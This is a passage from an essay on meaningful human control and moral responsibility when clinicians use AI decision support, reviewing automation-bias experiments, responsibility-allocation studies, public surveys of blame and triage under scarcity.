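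Doctors can also lose control over treatment decisions. According to Oliva, a doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score from the software risks legal liability and the loss of her licence, so the safest course for her is to follow the score even when she believes the patient needs the drug. Those who judge the software by whether prescriptions fall will call it a success even if some patients turn to illegal drugs or kill themselves.

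Pozzi and Santoni de Sio conclude that securing control requires changing power relations as well as improving screens and training. This includes changing who sets the penalties, who defines success and who takes part in designing the software. They warn that inviting patients to design meetings may achieve little if the designers have already decided what the problem is and listen only for answers that fit their view.

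One objection is that some patients lie to obtain opioids, and preventing addiction is a moral reason that the system should also track. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio can accept this, because they ask doctors to give patients the credibility they deserve, not to believe everything they say. A phone call to the pharmacy might have cleared up the pet's prescription. A more troubling objection is that their argument makes control depend on social justice. No health system is free of inequality, so perhaps no clinician has full control. But control comes in degrees, and some of the changes in power that would increase it are fairly small. For example, a medical board could promise not to discipline a doctor merely for prescribing against a score if she had examined the patient and recorded her reasons.

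### Authority to depart and the patient's part

Braun, Hummel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* that clinicians often decide quickly and on imperfect evidence. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio find three elements in Braun and colleagues' account of control: a human must be legally accountable, people must have a say in how others use their data, and clinicians must have the authority to decide when to follow a recommendation and when to depart from it. They object that the account doesn't explain how to check whether a particular clinician is in control. The nurse with the bare score has the authority to depart from it, but lacks the information and time to use that authority well.

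Patients could supply some of that information. In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) think patients should help to interpret an AI system's output as well as state their preferences. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers" who try to see the point of one another's contributions. Patients can help with interpretation without medical training, for example by asking "What is that based on?", which makes the doctor look for a reason of her own.

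Salloch and Eriksen expect such questions to reduce automation bias. They cite research in which people reasoned more carefully when they knew they would have to justify themselves but did not know which reasons others would accept. Warning doctors about automation bias has had little success, and experiencing a system's failures tends to reduce the bias only for the same kind of advice. Salloch and Eriksen propose showing the relevant data beside the recommendation, so that the doctor can consult them when the patient asks. The proposal is reasonable, but they have not tested it.

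Involving the patient would be hardest in triage. The man who nearly fainted may be too frightened or confused to question a rating, and the nurse has other patients waiting. Salloch and Eriksen accept that the patient's part must vary with the setting and with what the patient can manage. They respond to the concern about burdening patients by arguing that asking someone for reasons is different from making them liable for the outcome, so the man is not to blame for the delay if he forgets to mention his beta blockers.

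### When the clinician and the software disagree

A clinician's control matters most when she and the software reach different conclusions. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, compare this with asking a colleague for a second opinion. Two doctors who have similar expertise and see the same evidence are peers, so if one disagrees, the other should become less confident. They can then exchange reasons, and one may change the other's mind or they may agree that they need another test.

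Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI system is not a peer, however accurate it is. A radiologist can explain that a lump has smooth edges and has not grown for five years, but her argument will not change the system's output. She could adjust its settings until the output matched her diagnosis, but then it would no longer be a check on that diagnosis. They think software that highlights the features behind an output doesn't solve the problem, because she has to interpret those features using her own assumptions. She should not ignore the output without a reason, but she has no way to argue with it.

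Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before he can explain it. They think the first doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. His record is still evidence, though, and it would be reckless to ignore his diagnosis. The sensible course is to ask someone else, as Kempt and Nagel recommend.

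Their "rule of disagreement" requires a physician to get a second opinion from another physician when an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts her initial diagnosis. If the system agrees with her, she need do nothing more. In the case that Lang and colleagues describe, the radiologist who suspected cancer would have to consult a colleague before deferring to the AI. The rule does more to keep physicians answerable for a decision than to guarantee its accuracy. The colleague might have the same blind spots but could at least give reasons, and even if both doctors were wrong, they could tell the family why they had decided against a biopsy.

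It offers no protection when the physician and the system make the same mistake. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* cites an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that "false confirmation", in which clinicians uncritically accept an AI system's agreement with their own wrong assessment, affects 5% to 30% of clinical decisions. The figure depends on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

The size of the problem in triage depends on whether the nurse and the tool misjudge the same patients. Suppose again that nurses working alone would miss 15 of the 50 critically ill patients and raise as many false alarms as the tool. If their errors were independent of the tool's, both would miss only three patients (50 × 0.3 × 0.2). The nurses and the tool would disagree on 190 of the 1,000 arrivals, and a physician who spent five minutes on each would need almost 16 hours. If the physician always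 judged correctly, the department would miss three critically ill patients instead of the ten that the tool misses.

But a man with a normal pulse may well mislead both the nurse and the tool. If the nurses would also have missed all ten patients the tool missed, the rule would send none of them to the physician, and the department would still miss all ten after spending hours on second opinions. A hospital should therefore find out how far its nurses' errors overlap with the tool's before it adopts the rule. It would also have to make sure nurses assess each patient before seeing the tool's rating. Kempt and Nagel require the physician to form her own diagnosis first, since agreement means little if she has already seen the system's answer.

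Braun and colleagues doubt that these conflicts are really disagreements. A diagnosis is usually a judgement under uncertainty, so they treat the software's output as more evidence for the doctor to weigh. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, reply that doctors may still feel that the system is challenging their expertise. A doctor who expects to have to defend their judgement may avoid suggesting a rare disease, or wait for the system's diagnosis and agree with it.

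Kempt and colleagues use breast cancer diagnosis to distinguish a real disagreement between a doctor and an AI system from a simple error. The doctor might copy down the wrong treatment history, or the system might malfunction, misreading an image and reporting late-stage cancer in a patient who does not have it. The solution in either case is to find and correct the error. A real disagreement can arise when neither has made an obvious error, but the doctor sees no cancer where the system detects an early one.

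They call such a disagreement "meaningful" only if the doctor can understand how the evidence might have led to the system's suggestion. She then needs a reason for rejecting it, just as she would with a colleague's opinion. She still makes the final decision and has what they call the "prerogative to be wrong". If the system's suggestion matches her judgment and both are wrong, they think she is still responsible but may deserve less blame than a doctor who never consulted it. This seems right only if she made her own assessment first, because a doctor who copied the system's answer has not checked anything.

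The later paper is more optimistic than the earlier one about what a doctor can learn from an output. Kempt and Nagel argued in 2021 that she has to interpret it using her own assumptions. If so, she may be supplying the system's "reasons" herself, but this matters less when the output points to something she can check. For example, if the output is "Low risk: normal pulse" rather than just "Low risk", a triage nurse can respond that the patient takes beta blockers.

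### The missing threshold

The conditions do not specify how much control is enough. The tracking condition requires an arrangement to respond "robustly" to reasons, but a department could arguably meet it by acting on nine warning signs in ten or on only six. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed the literature and found no robust concept of meaningful human control for health. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers can apply it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio criticise Braun and colleagues for being too general, but they also do not specify how many minutes a nurse needs.

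Defenders can reply that medicine already relies on standards without exact thresholds, such as reasonable care. They can also use the conditions to show that one arrangement gives people more control than another, as with the two triage designs. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* makes the conditions more specific by asking that clinicians know a tool's tested performance, its known failures and the populations in its training data. It also holds that departing from an output should be as easy as accepting it, which a hospital can check by timing both.

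Hille and colleagues propose that control involves enabling people to exercise it, exercising it in practice, and evaluating whether it works. To evaluate control, a hospital could run a simulation with 50 past patients whom the tool had wrongly rated as low risk, all with signs that a nurse could have noticed. If nurses using the better design corrected 45 ratings and nurses shown only the score corrected 10, the hospital would know that the second group could override the tool largely in name only.

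If nurses corrected an intermediate number, such as 25 of the 50, it would be hard to decide whether to blame one of them for missing a similar patient on a real shift. Blame can come in degrees because control does, but a professional body must still decide whether to discipline her. The conditions identify what it should consider, such as her time, information and freedom to object, but not how much control she must have had to justify discipline.

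### The cost of checking

Checks take time, and clinicians who overrule accurate software can make care worse. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* accepts that a clinician may have a duty to use a tool that reduces errors, but argues that this is a duty to consult the tool and that she must still judge whether its output suits the patient. This argument is persuasive when she has information the tool lacks, but weaker when she has the same information and a worse record than the tool, because her judgement may only add errors.

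Good design can reduce both the extra time and the harmful overrides. Spending three extra minutes on each of the 60 low-risk patients on beta blockers would take three hours per 1,000 arrivals, whereas spending one extra minute on every low-risk patient would take more than 14 hours. To prevent harmful overrides, the hospital could let nurses raise a patient's priority on their own but require a physician's agreement to lower it. Nurses could then act on a worrying sign without being able to dismiss a correct warning from the tool by themselves. Other patients would wait longer if nurses raised priorities too often, so the hospital would have to track how many of the patients given higher priority were really ill.

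Kempt and Nagel admit that their rule gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. It also requires a second physician. They limit it to places that have experts, and hold that where there is no doctor, the need to provide care outweighs concern about dividing responsibility for misdiagnoses. A nurse working alone at night in a rural clinic may have only the AI tool to consult. On the conditional view, she is less to blame for following it than a doctor with colleagues nearby. If the health authority could have given her someone to phone and did not, it has to explain why.

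## What experiments show about clinicians' control and sense of responsibility

A nurse who can override a triage tool has little control if she cannot tell when it is wrong. People who hold clinicians fully responsible tend to assume that clinicians can often tell, while Habli and colleagues are more doubtful. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors wrong advice and recording whether they follow it. Other experiments measure how responsible people feel, which is separate from how responsible they are. Clinicians may blame themselves for a death they could not have prevented, or feel no guilt after being careless.

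### Whether doctors reject wrong advice

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians could consult ChatGPT. Half were meant to see error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group an answer came from.

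These physicians had training and used ChatGPT voluntarily, which might make the mistakes their own. Under Sparrow and Hatherley's test, that depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on ChatGPT given what they knew about it. A doctor who has usually found a program to be right has some reason to trust it, and these physicians had no way of knowing that someone had tampered with half of the cases. The result is better evidence about control, since being free to ignore the advice did not reliably protect them from it.

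Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that every physician in the trial had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the trial does not show that the course was useless.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a follow-up trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received wrong advice in three cases. As a remedy, one group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each suggestion. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval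 1.4 to 13.9).

So the harm wrong advice does depends partly on how the software presents it. Developers and hospitals decide that, which supports the view that they share responsibility. The trial cannot show which of the cues helped, because the same physicians saw both. The traffic light is itself AI advice. It may work well on errors a researcher has planted, but when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other three models may make the same one and produce a green light.

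*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports signs of overreliance, with software that made suggestions while the physician was still gathering information from a simulated patient. But a physician who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have reached the same diagnosis without it, because a misleading case can lead both the physician and the software to the same error. A shared mistake therefore does not show that one influenced the other.

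*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines AI advice on sepsis treatment, the kind of decision for which Imperial College London built AI Clinician. The researchers first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with the system's help. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by following every recommendation.

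This is good evidence against the dilemma that Habli and colleagues describe, because these physicians used the recommendation without accepting it blindly and often improved on it. It therefore supports the view that an expert who makes the final decision can fairly be held responsible for it. But 31.8% is the score they would have got by always following the system's recommendation, and they might have done as well as they did, or better, without any advice.

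In the same experiment, physicians who received a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. Lawton and colleagues suggested that clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability if the software gave predictions without a recommendation. They may be right, but the advice that gives doctors the most freedom will not always lead to the best treatment.

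The physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study may have coped better than those in the ChatGPT trial because they were specialists deciding about a condition they treat every week. Treatment advice may also be easier to correct than a diagnosis, since a doctor can accept a drug and change the dose. Neither study tested these explanations.

### Experience and the order of advice

The best-known evidence on whether experience protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists. The drop was smaller among very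 experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%, but they still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly.

If responsibility depends on control, a junior radiologist is less to blame than a senior one for following the same wrong suggestion. A hospital that lets the junior use the software unsupervised would then bear more of the responsibility.

Sánchez cautions that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. That may be true of mammography, but the same review describes a much worse tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. People who want hospitals to share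 responsibility would expect this, because only an organisation with many patients' records could have measured the error rate.

The hypothetical nurse using the triage tool faces a different kind of error, because the tool fails to raise an alarm. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. But it suggests that a missing alarm can make clinicians less vigilant, just as a wrong alarm can mislead them. A nurse who accepts a low-risk rating may have looked less closely because of it, without deciding to trust the tool.

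Clinicians' skills may also fade once they get used to AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose centres had introduced software that spots adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the software, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of cases in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, since the patients or the season could explain the drop. If further studies confirm the loss of skill, a doctor's power to overrule a system could become less useful the longer she works with it, as the cardiologist in Große's account of the stethoscope feared.

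*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The researchers had not expected the effect to be so clear in experienced clinicians. This finding gives some support to Kempt and Nagel's requirement that a physician make her own diagnosis first, although in triage doing so would take up some of the nurse's two minutes.

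### Decisions in the resuscitation room

Leaders of emergency teams treating badly injured children may have to decide within minutes, often without all the facts, whether to give blood or call a neurosurgeon. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied these decisions in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. They based 12 simulated cases on past patients at a children's hospital in Washington and recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other qualified staff from six US health systems. For each case, participants heard a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half, then had 30 seconds to answer.

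Each participant worked under three conditions. In three cases, they had no AI support. In another three, a display gathered the patient's injuries and vital signs as the report went on and highlighted abnormal ones. Mastrianni and colleagues call this information synthesis. In the remaining six, the display also showed the risk and a recommendation for each of the two treatments after the report ended. The researchers controlled the display and gave each participant three wrong recommendations out of 12. They told participants that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

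Participants decided correctly about 56% of the time without AI and roughly two-thirds of the time with AI synthesis and recommendations. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), and participants took no longer to decide. Synthesis alone was neither significantly better than no support nor significantly worse than synthesis with recommendations, so the study does not show that adding recommendations improved decisions.

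In about a third of the decisions with recommendations, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. The table shows what happened in the rest.

| What the participant did | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer given earlier | 88 | 29 |
| Changed a wrong answer to a right one | 15 | 1 |
| First answered afterwards, and was right | 29 | 6 |
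| Kept a wrong answer given earlier | 51 | 26 |
| Changed to a wrong answer, or first answered afterwards and was wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 203 | 71 |

Wrong recommendations seldom changed participants' minds. Participants who had the right answer abandoned it in only 2 of the 31 cases where a wrong recommendation appeared. Correct recommendations also had a limited effect, and participants who had the wrong answer changed it in 15 of 66 cases. In this experiment, automation bias did less harm than the tendency to stick with a first impression.

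These clinicians had about two minutes per case, like the invented nurse, and they did not simply accept the advice on the screen. So a short time limit does not always take away control. But they had trained for this kind of decision, somebody else examined the patient and reported the findings, and most of them had decided before they saw the advice. A nurse who sees the rating first and must examine the patient herself has none of these advantages. The few participants who had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared were also more vulnerable to it; six of them answered correctly and six incorrectly.

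Wrong recommendations did not lead to significantly worse decisions than correct ones, which is puzzling if recommendations help by giving people the answer. One explanation is that a recommendation that conflicts with a doctor's plan prompts the doctor to reconsider, which an emergency physician told the researchers was useful even when the AI was wrong. Another explanation is that 102 decisions with wrong recommendations were too few to reveal the harm, especially as participants had not seen the recommendation in 31 of them.

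Twelve participants said they had ignored the recommendations altogether. Others worried that they might not be free to do so in practice. One surgical resident thought they might be afraid to go against the AI because they had no idea how accurate it was. Some participants expected that departing from a recommendation could cause distrust in the team or legal trouble. In earlier interviews, physicians had raised the same legal concern about recommendations in the patient's record, where a lawyer could find them.

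Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that if overriding a recommendation makes a doctor more likely to face liability, the software reduces her authority while she keeps all of the responsibility. They want hospitals to set out in advance what authority and legal protection each team member has. The experiment did not penalise anyone for overriding the AI, so it cannot show how much fear of liability would change decisions. Participants who rejected a recommendation in the online exercise might act differently if a malpractice lawyer could later review their decision.

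### Whether assigning responsibility improves decisions

People sometimes defend full clinician responsibility on practical grounds, arguing that a doctor who knows she will have to answer for a mistake will take more care. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese research platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. After excluding nine who failed attention checks, they had 24 in each group.

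Each physician diagnosed five easy and five difficult written cases based on questions from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, physicians entered a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis with its reasons. They could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed. Otherwise they went on to the next case.

The groups differed in what the researchers told them about responsibility. Physicians in the full-responsibility group read that they bore all of it, and those in the equal-responsibility group read that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. Physicians in the group with what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility saw cues about accountability when they disagreed with the AI. The control group received no such instructions.

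| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

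Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. With only 24 people in a group, the true effect could still be a gain or a loss of about nine points. The physicians in the control group may also have already assumed that they were fully responsible, like the German trainees who said that using a language model didn't change their responsibility. In that case, the other group learned nothing new from the instruction. The result weakens the practical argument for full responsibility, but it doesn't affect Sparrow and Hatherley's argument, which concerns what a doctor has decided and whether she had good reason to decide it.

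The equal-responsibility group's error rate was almost 10 percentage points higher than the control group's. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (P = .07), so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it resembles the bystander effect that worries Bleher and Braun. Liu and Wu think this explanation plausible but did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. They also did not test the kind of shared responsibility that Di Palma and colleagues propose. The physicians read that developers would bear half the responsibility, but the developers had no duties in the experiment. Requiring developers to report which patients their software misjudges, and hospitals to pass this information on, could have quite different effects.

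Dynamic responsibility had the clearest benefit. Physicians in that group gave 172 correct diagnoses out of 240, compared with 142 in the control group (P = .004). They revised their answers about as often as the equal-responsibility group but gave far more correct final answers. All four groups started with similar accuracy, so the physicians who saw the cues seem to have been better at deciding when to change their minds. Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so we can't tell whether the cues helped physicians accept good advice or reject bad advice.

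It is also unclear whether the cues' benefit had anything to do with responsibility. The cues appeared when participants disagreed with the AI, and any prompt to recheck the case at that moment might have worked just as well. Researchers could test this by showing one group a neutral message, such as "please recheck the case", whenever they disagree with the AI, and showing another group a statement of full responsibility at the same moment. If both groups improved equally, timing would explain the benefit.

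The study has other limitations. The physicians knew which instructions they had received, and Liu and Wu acknowledge that this may have influenced how they revised their diagnoses. They worked on written cases, so no patient could be harmed and no court or employer would enforce the division of responsibility they had read about. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors may stop noticing the cues if they see them every day, as hospital staff already do with other alerts.

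The confidence figures also look too good. Liu and Wu describe the mismatch as the difference between a physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her accuracy, which is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The dynamic-responsibility group gave 68 wrong diagnoses. For the mismatch to average only 0.040 across all cases, these physicians would have needed almost complete confidence in their correct answers and almost none in their wrong ones, even though they submitted them. Averaging each physician's confidence and accuracy over the ten cases before comparing them would make a low figure much easier to reach, but it would show only that physicians knew roughly how many diagnoses they had got right, not which ones.

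Even if the benefit is real, a cue that depends on disagreement never appears when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. Kempt and Nagel's rule has the same weakness.

The experiment gives some support to the view that responsibility depends on control, because changing the working procedure seems to have had more effect than a general statement about who was responsible. It is more directly relevant to Vargas and McGeer, who justify holding people responsible by its effects on them, so on their view it matters a great deal whether a particular way of doing so improves decisions. Most philosophers would separate the question of whether holding someone responsible improves decisions from the question of whether that person is responsible. If doctors made fewer mistakes when they believed the developer would never be blamed, a hospital might have a reason to encourage that belief,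 but it would not follow that the developer was blameless.

### Feeling responsible with only one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured the feeling that Liu and Wu left out, but their participants were members of the public supervising a drone. The 274 participants watched videos of ten delivery flights that each ran into trouble, such as bad weather. They then had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from.

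In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six options.

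Participants could always reject all the actions, so nobody strictly had only one option. But they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and Faas and colleagues regard it as a pseudo-choice because doing nothing could not save the drone. An ordering screen that offers one treatment and a button to ignore it may feel much the same to a doctor. If she cannot leave the patient untreated and has no time to arrange something else, the button gives her little control over the decision.

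The AI's restrictions improved accuracy only when they left participants one option. The study did not detect higher accuracy among participants with two options than among those with six. Participants were most accurate when they had nothing to decide, which was also when they felt least responsible. This is a problem for anyone who wants a human supervisor both to make a system safer and to be responsible for it.

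Some of these findings probably apply to clinicians. People seem to feel less responsible for a choice someone else has made for them, and there is little reason to think doctors are an exception. A hospital could cut a doctor's options from six to two without making her feel any less responsible, even if it removed the treatment she would have chosen. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add a useless second option to make supervisors feel they have a choice.

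How strongly clinicians would react is much harder to predict. The participants had not accepted a duty to protect the drone, and they could not lose a licence if it crashed. A doctor accepts a duty to her patients before she uses the AI, and training and professional bodies reinforce it. Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed physicians in Belgium, who said they remained responsible although they had no control over how the software worked. A doctor with only one option might therefore feel more responsible than a volunteer supervising a drone, and possibly more than she should.

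No participant could have prevented the last crash, whether they had one option or six. If they were thinking of that crash when they answered, participants with several options felt more responsible than the others for something equally beyond everyone's control. They had chosen an action and watched it fail, and they may not have known that the alternatives would have failed too. The invented nurse could feel the same guilt about a patient who showed no sign of illness.

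People can also feel too little responsibility. Suppose software recommends a litre of fluid and offers no alternative, and a doctor clicks "accept" even though she can see that her patient is already overloaded with fluid. She may feel that the software decided, but she is to blame because she knew about the danger and could have refused. Even a doctor who had no reason to refuse would owe the patient an explanation, whether or not the decision felt like her own.

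These results therefore do not show that AI creates a responsibility gap. They do identify a danger for hospitals that rely on a person to check the software, because a supervisor who feels that nothing depends on her has less reason to pay attention. They also fit the view that responsibility depends on control, since participants linked their own responsibility to what they could do and what they knew. But participants noticed that they were losing control only when they had almost none left. So a hospital that wants to know how much control its clinicians have should test whether they can correct the software's mistakes, rather than ask them how responsible they feel. Hille and colleagues' proposal to evaluate control would require such a test.

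### Whom other people hold responsible

In one experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and told them it came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Defenders of full responsibility can use this result to argue that relying on AI is nothing new, since doctors followed bad advice from colleagues long before they had AI. If a doctor remains responsible after following a colleague's mistaken opinion, these defenders see no reason to excuse her when the mistake comes from software.

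Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, asked whether the public sees it the same way. They surveyed a representative sample in Germany and analysed the answers of 1,653 people who had understood the story they read. In the story, a physician examines an image of a patient's breast for a tumour and receives advice from either a colleague or an AI. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether the physician followed it. Respondents rated the moral responsibility of everyone involved from 0 (none) to 6 (full).

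Using AI did not reduce the physician's responsibility in their eyes. Respondents gave her or him an average of 5.22 with AI advice and 5.02 with a colleague's. They treated the adviser very differently, as the ratings for a physician who followed wrong advice and misdiagnosed Maria show:

| Whom respondents rated | Advice from a colleague | Advice from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 4.66 | 2.72 |
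| The colleague's instructors, or the AI's developers | 1.97 | 3.56 |
| The hospital's management | 2.37 | 3.19 |

Respondents held the colleague almost as responsible as the physician, whom they rated at 4.97. They held an AI less responsible, and assigned more responsibility to its developers and to the hospital where the physician used it. This is close to what Smith, Birchley and Ives argue for, since respondents gave the developers considerable responsibility but still held the physician responsible.

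Participants also assigned some responsibility to the AI, especially if they thought machines might one day become conscious. Most philosophers in this debate would call that a mistake. Krügel and colleagues point out that, excluding the AI's share, the total responsibility assigned to humans is lower with an AI than with a colleague (13.70 against 15.77 for a wrong diagnosis). They describe this as a kind of responsibility gap and suggest that people in healthcare might tolerate more errors if they expect less of the blame.

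The totals are weak evidence for such a gap. Replacing the colleague with an AI removes one person from the list, so we would expect the total for humans to fall even if nobody else's responsibility changed. Adding up the scores also treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, which is doubtful for blame. Respondents gave the physician, the management and the developers ratings at least as high as those of their counterparts in the story with a colleague. None of the three could expect these respondents to blame them less for choosing an AI adviser.

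The survey measures how the public judges a doctor, not how she would feel or what she deserves. Respondents knew whether Maria had a tumour, but the physician did not, and people who know the outcome often find a mistake more obvious than it was. Respondents also rated moral responsibility, whereas participants in mock-juror studies judge legal liability.

Public opinion does matter for Lang and colleagues' proposal that people volunteer to take responsibility, because, as Krügel and colleagues note, it can succeed only if the people affected accept it. Krügel and colleagues did not test whether they would, but their respondents already assigned responsibility to the developers and the hospital after an AI's mistake. A family in Maria's position might therefore welcome an apology from the company that made the software, but would probably still expect one from the physician.

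## Whether triage under scarcity changes the answer

In the survey by Krügel and colleagues, Maria came to harm because a physician followed wrong advice. When there are too few ventilators, surgeons or helicopters, some patients will come to harm for lack of care even if all the advice is right and the triage officer does everything correctly. A bad outcome under scarcity is therefore much weaker evidence that someone failed.

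Triage is also faster and more repetitive than treating one patient. A doctor treating sepsis can come back in an hour and change the dose, while a triage officer with 60 casualties makes 60 decisions in quick succession, and every bed she fills is unavailable to the next arrival. Experts may also disagree about what she should do. When DARPA (2022), the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme on battlefield triage, it described situations with no single right answer, in which two experienced leaders might decide differently.

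### Two patients and one ventilator

Suppose an 80-year-old woman and a 50-year-old man both need the last ventilator in a hospital. Software predicts how likely each is to survive, and its predictions are perfectly accurate.

| | Woman, 80 | Man, 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with the ventilator | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of survival without it | 10% | 10% |
| Gain from the ventilator | 50 points | 40 points |
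| Years of life expected after survival | 8 | 30 |
| Expected years gained | 4 | 12 |

The older patient should get the ventilator if the aim is to save as many people as possible, and the younger patient should get it if the aim is to save as many years of life as possible. Over ten such pairs, favouring the older patient would save one more person, while favouring the younger would save 80 more years of life. A lottery would give each patient an equal chance, and a first come, first served rule would favour whoever reached the hospital earlier.

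The software's predictions, however good, cannot determine which of these aims to pursue. If the screen shows only "ventilate patient B", somebody has already chosen an aim, as the designers of the chemotherapy tool did when they set its threshold.

### The officer's place in a chain of command

Choosing the aim of triage usually isn't the physician's job. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine for triage* (2025), a review of 27 papers, reports that during the pandemic medical staff scored each patient and the hospital system added further weights before allocating beds. It also reports that leaving such choices to staff when wards are full increases their moral distress. A military triage officer is in a similar position, since she typically uses the categories her medical service has set and the transport her commanders can spare.

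The people who wrote the triage criteria have to defend them. The triage officer has to explain how she applied them, whether she noticed facts they didn't cover, and whether she objected if they were plainly indefensible. An order does not excuse her if she knowingly applies a rule that puts every wounded prisoner last, whatever his injuries.

She also has to keep her decisions up to date. Military medicine classifies casualties as "expectant" when they are unlikely to survive with the care available. *Palliative and end-of-life care on the battlefield* notes that scarce resources or a delayed evacuation can put someone in this category, and that the classification may change as conditions do. Suppose a surgical team can operate on two of three casualties and the officer classifies the third as expectant. If a helicopter with room for him arrives an hour later, she would be to blame for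 not reassessing him, even if her original decision was right. The same review finds that training rarely prepares medics for these decisions, which is a failure higher in the chain of command.

Software can introduce its own triage criteria. *A reinforcement learning algorithm to optimize resource utilization in combat casualty care* describes a system that allocates fluids to treat the largest number of casualties. In simulations, it restored on average more than twice as many casualties as current US military guidelines did, though those guidelines were not designed for shortages. With ten bags of fluid, this aim favours five people who need two bags each over one who needs five. That may well be the right priority in a battle, but a commander who issues the system to medics has adopted it on their behalf and should be ready to defend it to the family of the person who needed five bags.

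### Danaher's case for leaving a gap

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, whereas most writers on the subject want to close them or deny that they exist. He calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and every decision leaves at least one of them unmet but still binding. The allocation of ventilators early in the pandemic is one of his main examples.

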